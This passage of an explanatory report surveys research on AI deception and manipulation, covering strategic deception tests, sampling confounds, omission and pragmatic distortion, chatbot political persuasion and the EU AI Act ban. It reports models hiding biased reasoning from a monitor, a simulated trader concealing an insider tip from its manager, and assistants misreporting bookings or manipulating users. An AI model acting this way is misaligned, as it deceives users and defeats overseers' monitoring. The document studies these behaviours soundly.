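In the Cardiff University post on types of influence, Klenk proposes replacing intentional influence with *non-accidental* influence. For example, YouTube's recommendations keep people on the site non-accidentally, because the system optimizes for that. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk instead looks at the person who has been manipulated and argues that an injustice explains that person's behavior. An injustice need not involve anyone's intentions, so technology could manipulate people even if it has no intentions.

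The explanatory test sensibly classifies cases that Jones and Bergen's definition had trouble with. A misprint in a railway timetable isn't there because it misleads passengers, so it isn't manipulation. Neither is an invented citation that a model produces by chance. But if training rewarded the shopping assistant for sales, and the false deadline survived because it rushed customers into buying, the deadline is manipulative, even if no one at the shop had thought of it.

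The test may still be too broad. A frightening rumour can persist because it bypasses people's reason, making them panic and pass it on before they think, but it would be strange to call the rumour a manipulator. Defenders of the test could accept that rumours manipulate, or they could limit the test to systems that adjust their behaviour to people's reactions, which rumours don't do in any organized way. The test is also hard for outsiders to apply, because it requires knowing how the behaviour arose and they rarely have access to a company's training records.

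### What would show that a model is being strategic?

Even if deception doesn't require humanlike intention, it matters whether a model produces falsehoods because they mislead someone, as in strategic deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares three levels of deception. A stick insect deceives passively, because it can't stop looking like a stick. A dog may have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden, so it whines even when it doesn't need to go out. A poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think.

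We can tell a habit, like a dog's whining, from a deliberate bluff, like a poker player's, by changing what the target knows. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. The same question arises for a model that researchers trained to summarize loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor missed. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or simply have learned to use harsher words for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the second, simpler explanation is more likely but would want to investigate.

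Striking examples are not enough to show that a model is scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to test similarly mundane explanations before saying that a model schemes.

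*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a simple example of a machine that appears to deceive without intending to. A stock trader flips two coins, one to decide whether it trades on a secret tip and the other to decide whether it admits or denies doing so. With fair coins, it trades on the tip and denies it a quarter of the time. A tester who sees only the results would conclude that the trader is dishonest, but it did not choose the denials to fool anyone. Weighted coins would change how often it makes these denials without making them deceitful.

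Language models also involve chance. At each step, a model scores the possible next words or parts of words, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. This makes it easy to read too much into an answer. Shkolnikov describes four such errors:

- *Deferred commitment* means treating a later answer as proof that the model had already made a decision.
- *Selection misattribution* means assuming that the model favoured a false answer when the random draw picked it.
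- *Utility misattribution* means treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without checking that the benefit of misleading someone contributes to it.
- *Emergence misattribution* means treating a deceptive strategy that came from the prompt or the training data as the model's own invention.

Shkolnikov tested for these errors with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Open weights let a tester read the scores a model gives to possible answers before one is drawn at random. In one experiment, the models were told to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. Every run was in exactly the same state until the question came, so the models couldn't have been reporting an earlier choice. When the prompt instead gave them a secret choice at the start, they gave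 that choice a probability of about 99.9%. When a model changes its "secret" answer during a test, it may therefore only be guessing.

In the next experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. Under the usual sampling settings, Gemma could give the false answer in only 123 of 480 cases, and Qwen in only 31 of 480. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model had scored the true answer higher. The settings therefore partly determined how dishonest the models appeared.

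One experiment reconstructs a 2023 test in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, acted on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. Shkolnikov asked the models whether they had received non-public information and measured how strongly they preferred the answer that concealed it. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager didn't already know about the tip than when she did. Concealing the tip made no difference to profits in this experiment. This kind of sensitivity to what the listener knows should help distinguish intentional deception from behavior that misleads without intent.

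The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 points respectively when it was phrased negatively. A person with a settled plan to fool Amy would probably keep to it under either phrasing. The models evidently used information about what Amy knew, but the results aren't good evidence that they had a stable aim.

The evidence that the models were pursuing profit was equally weak. Telling Gemma that its objective was to maximize returns increased its preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment saved the profits. If Gemma had been pursuing profit, the instruction should have reduced that preference when concealment lost the profits, but the preference rose by 3 points. Qwen's rose by 9 and 4 points in the same two cases. The instruction may just have led the models to act like a secretive trader. Shkolnikov treats this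 comparison as exploratory because checks suggested that the models hadn't reliably registered the payoffs.

Finally, Shkolnikov compared giving the models only a motive to conceal the tip with also telling them how to conceal it. Supplying the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models could still have worked out a deceptive strategy in other circumstances, though even a strategy absent from the prompt may come from the training data. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive objective originating in the model itself.

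That is a very high standard. People also learn to lie from others, and an employee who misleads customers on a manager's orders is still deceiving them. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside. The source of the objective matters to whether a model has aims of its own, but the experiment with Amy is more relevant to whether it deceives.

### Risk, blame and repair

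Many estimates of risk do not depend on what a model intends. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) calls an AI system's behaviour deceptive if it reliably misleads others. It lists causes including a developer who trained the system to deceive, errors repeated in the training data, and an inaccurate picture of the world. A customer who gives up a good phone plan because an AI system gave a false deadline loses the same amount of money whatever the cause.

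Strategy matters for predicting what a system will do next. A model with the wrong date for a phone plan will make the same mistake in a test as in the shop, but a model that misleads people when doing so is useful might behave well in the test because it detects that it is being tested. This is why Smith and colleagues concentrate on strategic deception, although they agree that other kinds can do serious harm.

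Blame depends more on knowledge or intent, but these can be a person's rather than the machine's. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, even when those systems act unpredictably. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks that having an aim and being reckless about how to achieve it is enough to make someone a manipulator. A company that rewards a model for getting a thumbs-up from users, without checking how the model gets it, could fit that description, especially now that the danger is well known. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation has to be intentional under the law in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Blaming the model itself would require much stronger evidence that it has aims of its own.

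To fix a system, developers need to know what causes its behaviour, and the cause may have nothing to do with intention. They can correct a wrong date in the data, change the sampling settings or stop rewarding the model for flattery. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure sycophancy and train a model to show less of it without deciding whether it is deceptive. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports a significant reduction in deception after training that targeted "belief misalignment", the gap between what listeners come to believe and the truth.

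The fix can also remove useful influence. Sahbane and colleagues made the defender in the war game honest by training it as though its actions couldn't affect the opponent. But in another game, where a player could earn points only by informing someone else, the same method left the player with nothing to learn. Rejecting only the policies that met the definition of deception produced honest reports in both games, but this method checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

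A fix for one kind of falsehood may also just change how a model influences users. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data for their booking assistant. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

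## When does a true argument become deceptive or manipulative?

The booking assistant's question about the weather in New York can't be false, because it is a question. The shopping assistant's list of phone plans contains no false sentences either, but it leaves out the cheapest plan, and a customer who reads it may well conclude that no cheaper plan exists. Nobody can mention everything, so some omissions must be harmless, and the accounts of deception and manipulation disagree about which ones.

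### Fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion

Shi and colleagues sort deception by how it works as well as by whether it is behavioural or strategic. *Fabrication* produces false content. *Omission* leaves out relevant information, such as a caveat. *Pragmatic distortion* misleads with technically true statements, through framing, selective emphasis or implication. For example, "our cheapest plan with a free phone" may be accurate, but a customer who doesn't need another phone may think it means the cheapest plan of all.

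They combine these three mechanisms with seven things that a model can misrepresent:

| What the model misrepresents | Fabrication | Omission | Pragmatic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Invented facts | Missing context | Selective evidence |
| Its own certainty | False confidence | Gaps it doesn't mention | Hedging that understates the doubt |
| Its reasoning | Made-up justifications | Skipped steps | Valid-looking arguments with hidden gaps |
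| Its sources | Invented citations | Not saying that a text is AI-generated | Real citations out of context |
| Its abilities | Claims to abilities it lacks | Limits it doesn't mention | Accurate claims that mislead about usefulness |
| Its future actions | False promises | Conflicting intentions it doesn't reveal | Promises it can keep that suggest more |
| Its goals | Claiming to share people's aims | Hiding that its aims differ | Describing its aims so as to obscure its priorities |

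The last two rows apply only to strategic deception, because a model has to have goals before it can misrepresent them.

The list of phone plans is an example of omission. If the assistant introduces it with "Here are your options", it is arguably a distortion too, because the phrase suggests the list is complete. The boundary between omission and distortion is vague, but they call for different tests. A tester needs to know what the model should have said to find an omission, and has to work out what a reader would infer to find a distortion.

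Testing for omission or pragmatic distortion is harder than checking a fact, which probably explains why fewer benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, cover them. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and report that all of them test fabrication, 18% test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. However, their own listing marks AbstentionBench, which checks whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, as testing only omission. The three that touch on distortion, though not as their main subject, are WOLF, in which models play the party game Werewolf and may mislead one another; ELEPHANT, which tests whether models flatter users by accepting their view of a situation; and PersuSafety, which covers unethical persuasion.

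A model can therefore do well on most honesty tests and still mislead people with true statements. AbstentionBench found a problem that the usual tests can miss. Training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at abstaining, even though it is supposed to make their answers more accurate. Shi and colleagues suggest that a strategic system might favour distortion because it is the hardest form to detect and penalize. The booking assistant's remark about the weather fits this prediction.

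They recommend extending existing benchmarks. A test that checks whether a model gives the right price for a phone plan could also check whether it mentions every plan that suits the customer, and then what the customer believes after reading the answer.

### Withholding facts from Bob

Some people withhold facts because they think the facts would mislead. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position, and she thinks he would be wrong to do so. She therefore doesn't mention them and persuades him with good arguments.

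Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and defines it by five conditions:

- the speaker is trying to persuade someone of a claim;
- the speaker sincerely thinks the claim is true and justified;
- the speaker knows of accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against it;
- the speaker deliberately leaves this information out for that reason;
- the listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

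Because of the fourth condition, ordinary selection doesn't count as manipulation. A speaker who has ten minutes and uses them for the strongest points isn't manipulating anyone, and neither is one who puts the best evidence first. But burying an awkward fact in the small print to hide it does count. Limited time also becomes a weaker excuse as a conversation goes on, and chatbots can hardly use it at all because they can talk for as long as the user likes.

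Breakey rejects the defence that Bob agreed to a discussion and ended up with a true belief. He argues that Bob didn't agree to a discussion in which Anna hid evidence, and that she has put her judgement in place of Bob's on a matter that is Bob's to decide. Bob may drop his new belief, and stop trusting Anna, once he hears the missing facts. Anna could also be wrong, and by hiding the evidence she loses the chance for Bob to correct her. Breakey allows exceptions for rare emergencies with very high stakes, and for teaching young children.

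The fifth condition matters most for AI. Breakey largely exempts salespeople and politicians because everyone expects them to give one side. The same goes for lawyers when jurors know that some evidence is kept from them. The hard cases are people with two roles. If your best friend sells cars, you might expect a frank opinion while your friend thinks of you as a customer. An AI shopping assistant is in a similar position because it works for the shop but talks like an adviser. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most readers didn't notice that their chatbot was selling.

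The assistant's list still isn't rational manipulation. Anna hides facts that she thinks would mislead Bob, whereas knowing about the cheaper plan would lead the customer to the right answer. This makes the list worse than what Anna does, and Breakey says that arguments outside the definition can be just as wrong. The definition also requires the speaker to sincerely hold a view, and it is unclear whether a language model can meet that requirement.

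### Tarsney's test

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes judging a statement only by its effect on the listener. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to leave people further from the answer they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions. In such conditions, people know every relevant fact that is available and have had enough time to think it over. It is manipulative if it tends to move their choices further from what they would endorse under the same conditions.

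"Available" means available to the public, for instance on the internet. The conditions are only semi-ideal because people may still overlook things or reason badly. Tarsney wants conditions that a researcher could create or at least approximate, and nobody can find out what a perfectly rational version of a customer would think.

For a yes-or-no question, the definition can be put in numbers. Suppose someone gives an answer a probability of *p* but would give it a higher probability, *q*, under semi-ideal conditions. A statement misleads them if it moves their probability further from *q*, either by lowering it or by raising it too far past *q*. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 70%, an argument that takes the person to 75% is fine. One that overstates the case and takes them to 95% is deceptive, even though it moved them in the right direction, because they end up 25 points from *q* when they started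 20 points away.

Tarsney leaves out mental states partly because philosophers will probably keep disputing whether AI systems have any. The intentions of the people behind a system can't always substitute for them. For example, a political campaign might use a model to write individual text messages to voters, and some might mislead without any of the staff knowing. Most importantly, a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous regardless of its mental states. Tarsney leaves out covertness for a similar reason, since people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them and still be harmed.

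The standard is what people would themselves endorse, because the alternative is to let a developer or regulator decide what they ought to believe. A system built to produce justified beliefs might apply Anna's reasoning in millions of conversations, concealing true evidence about vaccine side effects in case people overreacted to it.

Under Tarsney's test, Anna deceived Bob if he would have rejected her position after reading everything and thinking it over, but not if he would have accepted it anyway. Breakey thinks she wronged him in both cases. Susser and colleagues would agree with Breakey, because they think hidden influence harms people even when it leads them to the right choice. Tarsney's test covers what this report calls outcome harm, but not process harm.

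### The missing phone plan

Suppose the customer pays $40 a month. The assistant lists a new plan at $35 and leaves out one at $25 that offers the same service. The customer thought it 50% likely that $35 was the lowest price before reading the message, and 90% likely afterwards. Anyone who had seen the shop's full price list would put the probability at zero, so the message is deceptive about whether $35 is the lowest price.

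The list also correctly shows the customer that the new plan costs less than the old one, so it isn't deceptive about that question. Whoever applies the test has to choose which question to ask, and a shop would presumably choose this one.

To judge whether a speaker has manipulated someone's choice, Tarsney suggests comparing the option the person takes with the one they would have taken if the speaker had said nothing. A customer who would have stayed on the $40 plan is now $5 a month better off, so the list didn't manipulate them. A customer who was about to find the $25 plan on the shop's website is $10 a month worse off, so the list did manipulate them.

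The first result seems wrong, because the assistant still steered the customer away from the best plan in order to earn its commission. A tester could avoid this result by comparing the selective list with a complete list instead of with silence. By that comparison, both customers pay $10 a month too much. This small change to Tarsney's definition suits assistants especially well, because customers who ask for their options are relying on an answer.

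### Running the test, and what could go wrong

Tarsney would measure what people believe or choose before talking to the AI system, what they believe or choose afterwards, and what they endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can manage. For the phone shop, a tester could randomly divide customers into three groups. The first group would choose a plan unaided, and the second would choose after a chat with the assistant. The third would get every plan's terms, a calculator and an afternoon to compare the plans, and would then say what they would advise a customer like themselves to do.

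Prices are easier to compile than the information relevant to a political question. Reading all the public information relevant to immigration policy would take years, so somebody has to select from it, and that person could steer the result in the same way as a chatbot that picks its facts. Opposing sides could agree on the material in advance, but they would still have to agree on what is relevant, which is often what they disagree about.

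The order of the material may matter too. If people who read the economic evidence first end up with different views from those who read it last, there is no single belief to use as a baseline for judging the chatbot. Researchers can randomize the order and average the answers, but if the answers are very far apart, the average doesn't describe what any particular person would endorse.

Tarsney's definition can count an accurate statement as deceptive when the listener reasons badly. Suppose someone would still believe that phone masts cause illness after reading all the research. An accurate summary that changes this person's mind moves them away from what they would endorse, so it is deceptive by the definition. This happens because Tarsney doesn't assume that people deliberate well, since that would let experts overrule them. The definition also covers innocent mistakes, such as an invented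 citation or a misprinted timetable. "Misleading", which Tarsney uses for both deceptive and manipulative statements, is the better word for these cases.

Tarsney also estimates that evaluating a single model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce many variants of the same model. Tarsney therefore proposes *defensive systems*, AI systems trained to spot misleading statements by other AI systems and add the missing context. Publishers of AI-generated text would also have to disclose which model wrote it, the prompt they gave it and its full unedited output. A customer might then see a note about the $25 plan under the assistant's list, along with the shop's instruction to sell the other one. Defensive systems would reduce the human work, but they would still have to decide what is relevant, which is the test's main difficulty.

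Owain Evans and colleagues proposed a narrower standard in *Truthful AI* (2021), which Tarsney discusses. AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a contemporary system should have been able to recognize as "unacceptably likely to be false". This standard is much easier to enforce, because a checker can assess each sentence on its own without studying anyone's reaction to it. It would rule out the false claim that the old phone plan is ending, since the assistant could have looked up the date, but it would allow the selective list.

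Evans and colleagues expect users to deal with subtler tricks by asking questions such as "Would an impartial auditor judge that your last statement was misleading?" A truthful assistant that had misled them would have to say yes. Tarsney likes the idea but points out that people can't question an advertisement, that a capable system could discourage the right questions, and that many users won't think of them. For example, customers who wrongly believe there are no cheaper plans most need to ask about them but are unlikely to do so. The two standards work best together, with the narrow one applied to every sentence and Tarsney's used occasionally to check whole conversations.

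### Chatbots that argue with facts

Political persuasion is the best-studied case of influence through selected facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

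Hackenburg and colleagues report that the average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A 200-word text by GPT-4o shifted people by 6.1 points, and talking to the same model shifted them by about 3 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

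The researchers also randomly assigned the models different instructions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from psychology, such as recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, were less effective than the simple instruction. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much Susser and colleagues worry about targeting.

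The number of fact-checkable claims best predicted the persuasive effect. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when it was instructed to use information, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

Unfortunately, the claims also became less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, according to a model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The figure fell when the most persuasive models received the most persuasive instruction:

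| Model | Accurate claims with other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

In the most persuasive settings, a chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

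The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. They also found no evidence that inaccurate claims increased persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. They think the inaccuracy was probably a by-product, since a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones.

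The experiment with made-up information is weaker evidence than it looks. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment hardly compares a truthful chatbot with a lying one. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* states that AIs are equally persuasive when lying, which is more than this comparison can support.

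### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published a companion study in *Nature* at the same time. In the United States, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Scientific American reports larger shifts among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told the magazine that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

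The researchers had told these chatbots to be truthful, but Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots still got facts wrong. It also reports that arguments based on facts worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. The Japanese press release from Nature Asia (2025) notes that the chatbots for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Telling chatbots to be truthful therefore doesn't guarantee that the chatbots for each side will be equally truthful.

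The psychologist Tom Stafford thinks these results are good news. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), he argues that the models have no magic words and change minds as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. He also argues that if the models start spreading lies, people will learn to distrust them, just as they can distrust books. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* similarly attributes the effect more to accumulated factual claims than to psychological manipulation.

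Facts persuaded people more than the psychological techniques did, which supports Stafford. But 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation would be nearly three a minute, and nobody can check them at that speed. People may have weighed the evidence, or they may have been impressed by the amount of it, like the audience that the member of Congress overwhelmed with acronyms. The experiments don't separate these explanations. Stafford also concedes that when a model picks claims for how they sound, regardless of truth, its behavior resembles what philosophers call bullshitting. Klenk, who thinks manipulators are indifferent to reasons, might well count that as manipulation.

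The fact-checks also have the gap that Shi and colleagues found in the benchmarks. They rate each claim separately, so they can detect fabrication but not omission. A chatbot could score 100% for accuracy while leaving out every fact that favours the other side. Rand himself says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

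*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* comes closer to the comparison Tarsney wants. In this 2025 study, 2,858 people in the UK learned about political issues either by talking to an AI system or by searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to the same extent. An internet search roughly approximates semi-ideal conditions, so the result suggests that chatbots don't generally lead people away from what they would find on their own. It doesn't show that the same is true of a chatbot set up to win an argument.

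### How the accounts classify a political chatbot

Suppose a chatbot argues for one candidate with many facts, most of them true, and that voters know which side it is on.

| Account | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Persuasion, unless someone means to hide how the chatbot works on voters |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | A mixture: rational persuasion where the facts are sound, manipulation where it misrepresents them in ways likely to damage voters' judgement |
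| Jones and Bergen | Persuasion, and deception wherever voters believe a false claim, intended or not |
| Shi and colleagues | Fabrication where claims are false, with omission and distortion still to be tested |
| Breakey | Not rational manipulation, because voters expect an advocate to give one side |
| Tarsney | Misleading for voters whom it moves away from what they would endorse with all the information |

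Jones and Bergen might even call the deception strategic, because false claims became more common when the researchers asked for information-heavy persuasion. But if the inaccuracy was a by-product, the models didn't make false claims because those claims would mislead, so Shi and colleagues' stricter definition wouldn't apply.

Susser and colleagues and Breakey are lenient because voters know what they are dealing with. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but it still persuaded them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a study of 2,144 people, ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions. Telling people beforehand that it was biased against their party reduced its effect by 28%, so most of the effect remained. People who discounted what ChatGPT told them after this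 warning were often discounting good arguments, because it had instructions to argue for the consensus among economists without making up evidence.

Tarsney's test is much stricter for advocates. Suppose a voter could talk to either the chatbot for Harris or the one for Trump, and each would shift the voter towards its own candidate. Because the chatbots push in opposite directions, at least one must push the voter away from the view he or she would hold after reading everything and reflecting on it, even if neither chatbot says anything false. If the voter already holds that view, both chatbots mislead.

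The same reasoning applies to human campaigners, yet hardly anyone would call them deceptive for arguing for their own candidate. Tarsney accepts this difference and argues that AI should meet stricter standards. We let a car maker advertise a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one, because people are used to such advertisements and companies can do only limited harm with them. Neither reason is as strong for a system that can hold millions of conversations at once. The models have also improved since these experiments, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an advantage over human experts. Even so, Tarsney wouldn't ban one-sided chatbots, provided that voters received each argument together with the facts it left out.

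## What makes persuasion by a machine harmful, and where do rules draw the line?

Tarsney judges an argument by where it leaves people, whereas Breakey and Susser and colleagues also care how it got them there. El-Sayed and colleagues give each concern a name. *Outcome harm* is harm in what people come to believe or do, such as wasting money or hurting someone. *Process harm* is harm in the way the influence works on them, whatever follows from it, and it consists mainly of damage to their autonomy. Rational persuasion and manipulation can each end well or badly:

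| | Ends well | Ends badly |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | An accurate comparison leads a customer to a cheaper phone plan | Sound advice about healthy eating leads someone into an eating disorder |
| Manipulation | A chatbot uses hidden cues to get a smoker to quit | A chatbot convinces someone that they have no friends, and they harm themselves |

In the diet case, the person weighs the system's reasons and agrees with them, but then becomes so strict about food that they fall ill. The system argued properly. People can also cause harm by acting on good reasons when they lack a relevant fact. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

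Outcomes also vary from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. This is one reason El-Sayed and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to the process of persuasion. Companies' policies have mostly dealt with outcomes, for instance by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. That works in clear cases, but people often disagree about which outcomes are harmful, and they agree much more readily that manipulation is harmful. A developer can also examine what its model writes before release, but it can't observe what users do with the advice.

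El-Sayed and colleagues also expect less manipulation to lead to fewer bad outcomes, because people make worse choices when someone exploits their biases. This is plausible but not certain. When Akbulut and colleagues later tested a model on people, how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it changed their minds.

Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm, even if it fails, because it tries to undermine someone's reasoning. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for that person. This definition of outcome harm is too narrow. An AI system that manipulates someone into attacking a neighbour harms the neighbour most, and the attacker might even gain.

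El-Sayed and colleagues list eight types of harm that AI persuasion can cause: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy harm. Damage to autonomy is what makes a persuasive process harmful, but it can also be a result of persuasion. Someone might come to rely on a chatbot for every decision, even if all the arguments that led them to do so were sound.

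### Wrong in itself, but sometimes justified

El-Sayed and colleagues follow Noggle in calling manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, which means it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it.

Suppose a company wants to teach its staff about phishing, fraud that tricks people into giving away passwords. It has an AI system write fake phishing emails that play on the employees' habits and fears, and doesn't tell them it is a test. The deception is brief, and afterwards the employees are better at spotting real fraud. A flat ban on manipulation would rule out this training, while someone who looked only at results would find nothing to regret. On the pro tanto view, the training can be justified, but the deception still counts against it. The company therefore owes its staff an explanation afterwards, which it wouldn't owe them for handing out a leaflet about fraud,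 and it should use the leaflet instead if that would work just as well.

The manipulator usually decides whether the benefits justify the manipulation, and the target can't object to something they don't know about. People are good at convincing themselves that a trick is for someone else's benefit, and the model that Williams and colleagues trained justified its harmful advice in the same way. So it seems safer for someone else to set rules beforehand about which benefits are large enough, like the rules doctors follow.

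Cohen thinks that some manipulation is an innocent part of human dealings. If so, there may be no wrong to outweigh in the mildest cases, such as baking cookies before showing a house to buyers. The disagreement matters less in practice, because a very small wrong is easy to outweigh.

### People who ask for a push

Some people want to be persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues mention the demand for persuasive techniques in weight management, educational coaching and skills training. Someone who hires a fitness coach, for example, already knows that exercise is healthy and wants to be persuaded to do it.

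An openly pushy coach isn't manipulating anyone if manipulation has to be hidden. If open pressure can also be manipulative, the coach does nothing wrong only because the client consented to it. The client decided in advance, while thinking clearly, that feeling guilty for ten minutes is better than skipping another session, so the guilt helps the client do what they chose.

Consent to being pushed covers only some methods and goals, though. A client who tells an AI coach to be tough has agreed to nagging and perhaps to guilt, but probably not to a false heart-rate reading, and certainly not to the coach using the same tone to sell protein powder. People also change their minds, and a coach that treats "stop" as another excuse to overcome no longer has their consent.

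El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in adapting to a person, as a good coach does with a client. Giving someone with a history of burnout the reasons for taking a break that apply to them, for example, is part of rational persuasion. But knowing such things about a person also makes manipulation more effective, because someone prone to anxiety may respond strongly to frightening claims.

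El-Sayed and colleagues are more suspicious of warmth. They hold that AI systems have no mental states, so they see a risk of deception whenever a system builds rapport by acting as though it cared. An AI fitness coach that claims to be proud of its client, for example, gives the impression of having feelings. Not everyone accepts that all AI systems lack mental states, but most people would probably doubt that a fitness app feels pride. Whether a client is deceived depends on whether they believe it does.

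### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of AI manipulation since 2 February 2025. Point (a) of Article 5(1) covers the techniques an AI system uses, and point (b) covers the people it uses them on. The European Commission explains how it interprets both points in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025).

Point (a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

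- someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by making them appreciably less able to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have;
- this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

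*Subliminal* techniques work outside people's awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly for anyone to notice. The European Commission also counts misdirection as subliminal, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another.

*Purposefully manipulative* techniques undermine people's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. They don't have to be hidden. The Commission refers to a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, that includes people who know about the influence but can't resist it. An AI system that openly tempted a recovering alcoholic, as Gorin's rival did, could therefore meet this condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as aimed at AI that manipulates people without their noticing. That description fits the most typical cases and the first draft of the law, which mentioned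 only subliminal techniques. But the European Parliament wanted a broader ban, and the final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques.

*Deceptive* techniques present false or misleading information. Covering misleading information makes the ban considerably wider. The Commission takes guidance from EU consumer law, under which the EU's highest court has held that accurate information can mislead if the way it is presented distorts the decision. The shopping assistant's list of phone plans, which leaves out the cheapest one, could be deceptive in this sense even if everything on it is true.

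### Manipulation that nobody intended

As the European Commission reads the word "purposefully", the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. A technique counts as purposeful if it "objectively" aims to control people's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. A system may have learned such techniques from its training data, or because they earned it good ratings from users. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on this point.

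The rules are more lenient about truly accidental behaviour. A chatbot that makes something up, such as a citation, may fall outside the ban, and probably does if its provider has warned users about its limits, has built in safeguards and doesn't offer it for sensitive uses such as health or elections.

The Commission doesn't say exactly how to tell learned manipulation from incidental manipulation. A sensible way would be to apply the explanatory test from Cardiff University's post on machines and manipulation, which is whether the behaviour occurs partly because it bypasses people's reason.

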